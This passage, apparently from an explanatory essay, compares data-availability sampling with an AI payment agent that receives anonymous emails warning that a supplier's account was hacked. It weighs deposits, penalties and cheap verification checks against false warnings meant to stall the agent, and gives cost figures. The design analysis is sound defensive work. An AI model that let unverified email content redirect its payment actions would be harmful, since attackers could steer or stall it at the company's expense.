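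Feist proposes that each user test the block. The producer first encodes the data so that, for example, any half of it is enough to reconstruct the rest. A user then requests 100 randomly chosen pieces. If less than half the data were available, the chance of receiving all 100 would be below one in 10^30. Users no longer need to decide whether to believe a warning, because the test takes little work and is almost always right.

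### An AI system that anyone may warn

An AI agent that reads email or web pages is in the same position as the users who receive those warnings. Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice when an anonymous emailer claims that someone has hacked the supplier's account. The agent holds the payment, and an employee investigates but finds nothing wrong. The emailer may have lied, or a thief may have seen the investigation coming and restored the correct bank details.

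Penalties don't solve this, because the anonymous sender has put down no money for the company to take. If the company fined the supplier instead, anyone could harm a supplier by sending an email. If it fines nobody, the sender of a false warning loses only the time spent writing it. Requiring a deposit would stop most false warnings, but it would also stop true ones from a junior employee at the supplier who noticed the hack.

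The company could accept free warnings but have them trigger only a check. For instance, the agent could call the supplier on a number it already has, and hold the payment only if the call confirms the problem. Someone who wants the agent to stop without a check would have to put down a deposit.

Suppose holding a payment costs $500, a check costs $2 and an email costs the attacker one cent. The leverage ratio for checks is still 200, the same as for the taxi fleet, but a thousand false emails would cost the company $2,000 instead of $500,000. The company could reduce this further by limiting free checks per day, but an attacker could then use up the limit each morning and keep honest warnings from being checked.
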